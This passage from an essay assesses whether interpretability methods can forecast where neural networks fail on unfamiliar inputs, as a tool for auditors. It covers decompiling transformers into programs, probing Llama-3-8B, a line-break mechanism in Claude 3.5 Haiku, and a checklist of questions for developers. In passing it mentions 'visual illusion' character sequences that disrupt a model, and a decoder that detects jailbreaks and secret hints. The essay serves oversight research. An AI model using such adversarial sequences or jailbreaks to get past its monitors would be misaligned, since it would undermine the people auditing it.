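The list makes the sign look better than it is. Ten of the 18 failures are snapshots of two networks, taken before training had finished. The researchers also kept some networks so that they would have successes and failures on the same task, which means the list isn't a random sample. And nine of the 18 got more than 3% of inputs wrong at the training lengths, an error rate anyone would have noticed. At least eight of the other nine were more than 99% accurate at those lengths, so for them a failed extraction pointed to a problem that a test on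 short inputs would have missed.

On formal languages the sign is much less reliable. The researchers report one network for each of 17 languages:

| | Generalised | Did not generalise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiled | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Not decompiled | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Three of the eight networks that resisted decompilation (38%) failed on longer inputs, compared with 18% of all 17 networks. Treating resistance as a warning of failure would therefore have given five false alarms out of eight. Successful decompilation was more informative, since none of the nine decompiled networks failed, but with so few networks, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

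An auditor would also test a network on short inputs, so its resistance to decompilation would add less information. Two of the three networks that fell below the 90% bar on longer inputs also made errors at the training lengths, where they were 98.9% and 68.1% accurate. The other six networks that resisted decompilation were perfect at the training lengths, and only one of them fell below the bar on longer inputs, at 88.3%.

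One of the five false alarms may prove correct. It concerns strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. To decide whether a string may stop, the network has to find the most recent symbol that isn't a 2 and check whether it is a 0. The network did this perfectly at every length tested, yet decompilation failed. C-RASP can't express this language, and earlier researchers found that transformers struggle to generalise perfectly on it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their network may have done well because they didn't design difficult test strings.

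If the three symbols are equally likely, the most recent symbol other than 2 is among the last five in 99.6% of random strings, however long they are. Long random strings therefore rarely require the network to use symbols from far back. An auditor concerned by the failed extraction could test the network on a 0 followed by a hundred 2s, and then on a 1 followed by a hundred 2s.

### Ten networks for each task

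The repeats with ten random seeds on each of eight algorithmic tasks give a larger sample:

| Task | Decompiled | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying distinct tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copying distinct tokens in reverse | 9 | 8 |
| Copying strings with distinct adjacent pairs | 7 | 10 |
| Interleaved majority | 2 | 0 |
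| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| All tasks | 56 | 56 |

The totals are equal, but they don't count all the same networks, as the row for interleaved majority shows. The study reports only the counts for each task, but these set limits on the overlap. Between 3 and 8 of the 56 decompiled networks (5% to 14%) did not generalise. Of the 24 networks that resisted decompilation, between 16 and 21 (67% to 88%) did not generalise.

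The sign therefore did better here than on formal languages. But 17 of the 24 alarms come from interleaved majority and counting, where 19 of the 20 networks failed to generalise. Someone who predicted failure on those two tasks and success on the rest would have been wrong about 6 of the 80 networks. Decompilability gives the wrong answer for at least 6 and possibly as many as 16. (The comparison is a little unfair, since one has to see the results to know which two tasks to choose.)

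Extraction from short inputs alone can give false reassurance, since three of the six failing networks passed its first stage when only short inputs were used. Extraction doesn't need correct answers, so if an auditor has long inputs but can't measure accuracy on them, a failed extraction could still serve as a warning. The study doesn't compare this warning with ones that take less work, such as low confidence on the same inputs.

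### Predicting whether a language model will be right

Auditors are more likely to deal with language models, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues haven't applied their method to those. Huang, Tao and colleagues did make predictions about one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. Their methods start from a small causal model that earlier research proposed and checked. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The causal model for this task has one variable for whether the price is above the lower amount and another for whether it is below the upper amount, and the answer is yes if both are true.

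To locate each variable, the researchers look for directions in the network's activity whose values, when swapped between two prompts, change the answer as the causal model implies. They then use these directions in two ways.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, transplants a variable's activity from a new prompt into runs on k familiar ones. The score is

score = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[answer in run i = answer implied by the causal model].

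If eight of ten runs give the implied answer, the score is 0.8. A high score is a prediction of a correct answer.

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read a variable's value from the same activity. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. It should be low if the activity lies between the regions for two values, or far from all of them. This method needs no extra runs and can work from the prompt alone, before the model writes anything.

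The next table gives results for one change to each task. The last three columns are AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones. For confidence, each row shows the result for the best version.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
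| Choosing the right name, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation has its largest advantage on tasks with a clear procedure. The multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, and the causal model captures little more than their shared format. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 to 0.79). Value probing is erratic. It beat confidence on price questions with typos (0.87 to 0.78) but did worse in three of the rows above.

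Only one of the ten changes tested length itself, and it lowered the model's accuracy only from 97% to 96%. On these prompts, one version of confidence scored 0.93 and value probing scored 0.85. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a model behaves as inputs grow.

The predictions are also much less specific than an extracted program's, because they cover only whether an answer will be right. Counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new prompt, and both methods need a causal model of the task. Huang, Tao and colleagues acknowledge the need for prior knowledge and suggest that automated methods might eventually supply it. They also chose changes already known to reduce accuracy, but an auditor often won't know which changes matter.

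Their test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes a method's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced test set, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. But after the change in currency format, the model is still right 91% of the time. In 1,000 prompts, the method would flag 72 of the 90 wrong answers and 182 of the 910 right ones, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

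### A model that misjudges its place in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting a particular kind of mistake. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, determines where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Unlike a person, the model can't see when a line is full, because it receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens.

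In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line contains 42, ending in "also called". If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would grow to 51, so the model has to start a new one. The researchers found that it does this in three steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, and estimates the line width from earlier lines.
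2. Attention heads compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain.
3. The model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and breaks the line if the word won't fit.

The model stores the character count across several dimensions rather than as a single number. As the count goes from 1 to 150, the average activity in an early layer moves along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. To check whether the curve matters, the researchers replaced the activity for one count with the average for another. Doing this in only those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

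The model adapted to every line width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability. But the researchers also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that hijack particular attention mechanisms and disrupt the model's tracking of its position in the line. This kind of result could be useful to an auditor, because someone who tested the model on ordinary prose would have little reason to try these sequences, and accuracy on ordinary prose doesn't reveal the problem.

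Still, the account is a description in words and geometry, so an auditor can't run it on a thousand new documents and store a prediction for each. A strict forecast would have to specify the word in each document where the model will break the line too early or too late. The illusions also depend on unusual characters, so they don't show whether the mechanism still works on longer lines or documents.

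According to Gurnee and colleagues, studying such curves is also "expensive in researcher time" and becomes difficult for concepts more complex than a count. They first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and by swapping activity between prompts, but made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly. An auditor with a few weeks and an unfamiliar system could easily make the same mistake.

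### From a diagnosis to a repair

Auditors can also use an account of a model's internals to forecast what will fix a known failure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered yes to every question and was therefore right exactly half the time. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

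Inside the model, however, the direction from which it reads its answer separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with 75% of the separation achieved by the best direction the researchers could find. But even the lowest score fell on the yes side of the threshold. If this diagnosis is right, subtracting one constant from all the scores should restore most of the lost accuracy. Doing so raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, although the researchers always set the constant using different types of problem from the one they tested it on. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also moved the scores towards the threshold, largely kept their order, and raised accuracy to 82%.

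These predictions came from the diagnosis and could have been wrong. However, they concern the effects of repairs, not the model's original failure, which was obvious from the start. The main benefit for auditors is that they can distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. The second model may suddenly improve when a user changes the prompt, which matters a great deal if the ability is dangerous.

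A different approach is to train a network to make the predictions. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an encoder that compresses a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that uses the list to answer questions about the model in plain language. The system can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), secret hints, and attributes of the user that the model has inferred. It doesn't need a causal model of each task, so it could cover far more behaviour than the methods above.

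But the decoder is a trained network too, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the model it describes. An auditor can, by contrast, read an extracted program and work out by hand where it should break. The decoder also needs the model's activity on an input before it can predict anything about that input.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Most evaluations judge models by their outputs, such as their accuracy on held-out data, success rates against other models or benchmark scores. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that examining a model's internals could also become a form of evaluation, because two models with the same scores may work in very different ways. The paper requires claims about a model's internals to be open to refutation, to hold up when others repeat the analysis, and to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

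In the paper's main example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose the doctor's gender, and it chooses male. Suppose one neuron causes the choice, and in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might respond to men. Both readings fit all the training data, just like the bracket rules with and without a depth limit. The readings lead to different forecasts for a sentence about a female doctor, so an evaluator has to test such sentences before deciding whether there is a bias to fix.

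None of the four families of methods that the paper rates meets all three conditions. Reading attention patterns meets none. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Even a feature that seems meaningful can be fragile. The paper cites a study in which a feature tracked refusals in chat conversations but not when the same model processed ordinary web text.

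The decompilation study gives some idea of how extracted programs would rate, though the paper doesn't rate them. The programs are easy to refute because each gives a definite output for every input. Their reproducibility is mixed. The researchers compared the numbers in the matrices of networks that were trained from different seeds but had the same pruned graph. The average correlation was at least 0.94 on three tasks but only 0.67 on reverse copying. The programs don't yet have a track record of predictions.

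*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common disappointment in the field. A probe may accurately detect a property in a model's activity, yet pushing the activity in the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Or researchers may suppress a behaviour on their test set by removing a circuit, then find that the circuit is brittle when the inputs change. One sceptical response is "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters improve their methods against measurable proxies and worry less about understanding the model.

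The forecasting test should suit both camps, because it measures how well predictions match the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The pragmatists are right that an auditor need not prefer a program to a confidence score that is easier to compute and predicts failures equally well. But a score tested only on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones, as may an explanation tested the same way.

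### What stands in the way

Nobody has a readable program for a whole language model, and there may not be one. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express everything a language model has learned, because its training data are so varied. Their formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines for an exact translation of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, so pruning would have to remove almost all of them. Their method also assumes a separate learned vector for each position, but most recent language models encode position differently.

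Language models might contain short programs for individual tasks, and induction heads are a possible example. Extracting one of these programs would be a real advance, but an auditor could use it to forecast the model's output only while the model is using it. Another part of the model may take over when the input looks different, so a developer would need to explain what triggers the program as well as what it does.

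Lengths also have a natural order, so if a program matches the network at every length tested up to 150, there is some reason to expect it to match at 160. Changes of currency, language or user have no such order, so success on two of them is little evidence of success on a third. In the small networks whose failures researchers have explained, some quantity, such as nesting depth, the number of repetitions or the length of a run of 1s, went outside a range. If an explanation identifies a quantity like this, an auditor can test its values in order, even when the inputs don't get longer.

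The test can be used on open-ended answers, because match accuracy needs no correct answer. It is harder to define "the same output", since two differently worded paragraphs will almost never match token for token. One solution is to sort outputs into a few categories, such as whether the model refuses a request or whether it uses a certain tool, and forecast the category. Huang, Tao and colleagues do something similar when they extract the relevant name or fact from a longer answer. However, a forecast of one category out of two is much easier to get right by luck.

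Someone still has to judge which answers are successes and which are failures. If experts disagree about whether an answer is good, an auditor can test whether the program predicts that answer but can't say whether the program has predicted a failure.

### What to ask a developer

Suppose a developer says that its model copies reference numbers out of documents by looking up the last few tokens it has written, and offers this explanation as evidence that the model will copy reliably from very long documents. The auditor doesn't have to settle whether the explanation is elegant or plausible. It would be more useful to ask the following:

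1. **What does the explanation forecast that a description of the task doesn't?** In this case, the model should make errors when two reference numbers share a run of tokens, and it should then continue with the wrong number. If the developer can't name any such case, the explanation adds little to a record of past accuracy.

2. **Will the developer commit to the forecast first?** The auditor should receive the complete program, or a hash of it, before anyone runs the model on the test documents. The auditor should also choose the documents and include some that contain near-duplicate numbers. Random documents alone aren't enough, since even 300 of them without an error are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

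3. **Which inputs did the developer use to find the explanation?** If they included long documents, the auditor can ask for a version based only on shorter ones, or test at lengths beyond any that the developer used.

4. **Where does the explanation stop applying?** The answer should refer to something that the auditor can check in a document, such as its length or the longest run of tokens that two numbers share. "Normal documents" is too vague.

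5. **How many attempts failed?** Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report their failed extractions alongside the successful ones. A developer who shows one successful explanation should say how many tasks and models it tried.

6. **Do simpler predictors do as well?** The developer should report the model's own confidence and a rule based on document length, tested on the same documents.

7. **What happens when someone intervenes on the model?** Good forecasts can come from a by-product of the mechanism, as the attention patterns in bracket networks showed. If the developer plans to repair the model on the basis of the explanation, or to rely on it well beyond the tested lengths, the auditor should ask to see the lookup change when the developer overwrites the activity that is supposed to carry it.

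8. **Does the explanation describe the version now in use?** Retraining can change the mechanism even if the task, the architecture and the accuracy stay the same. All ten networks that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained to copy strings with distinct adjacent pairs generalised to longer inputs, but the seven they could decompile yielded four different programs.
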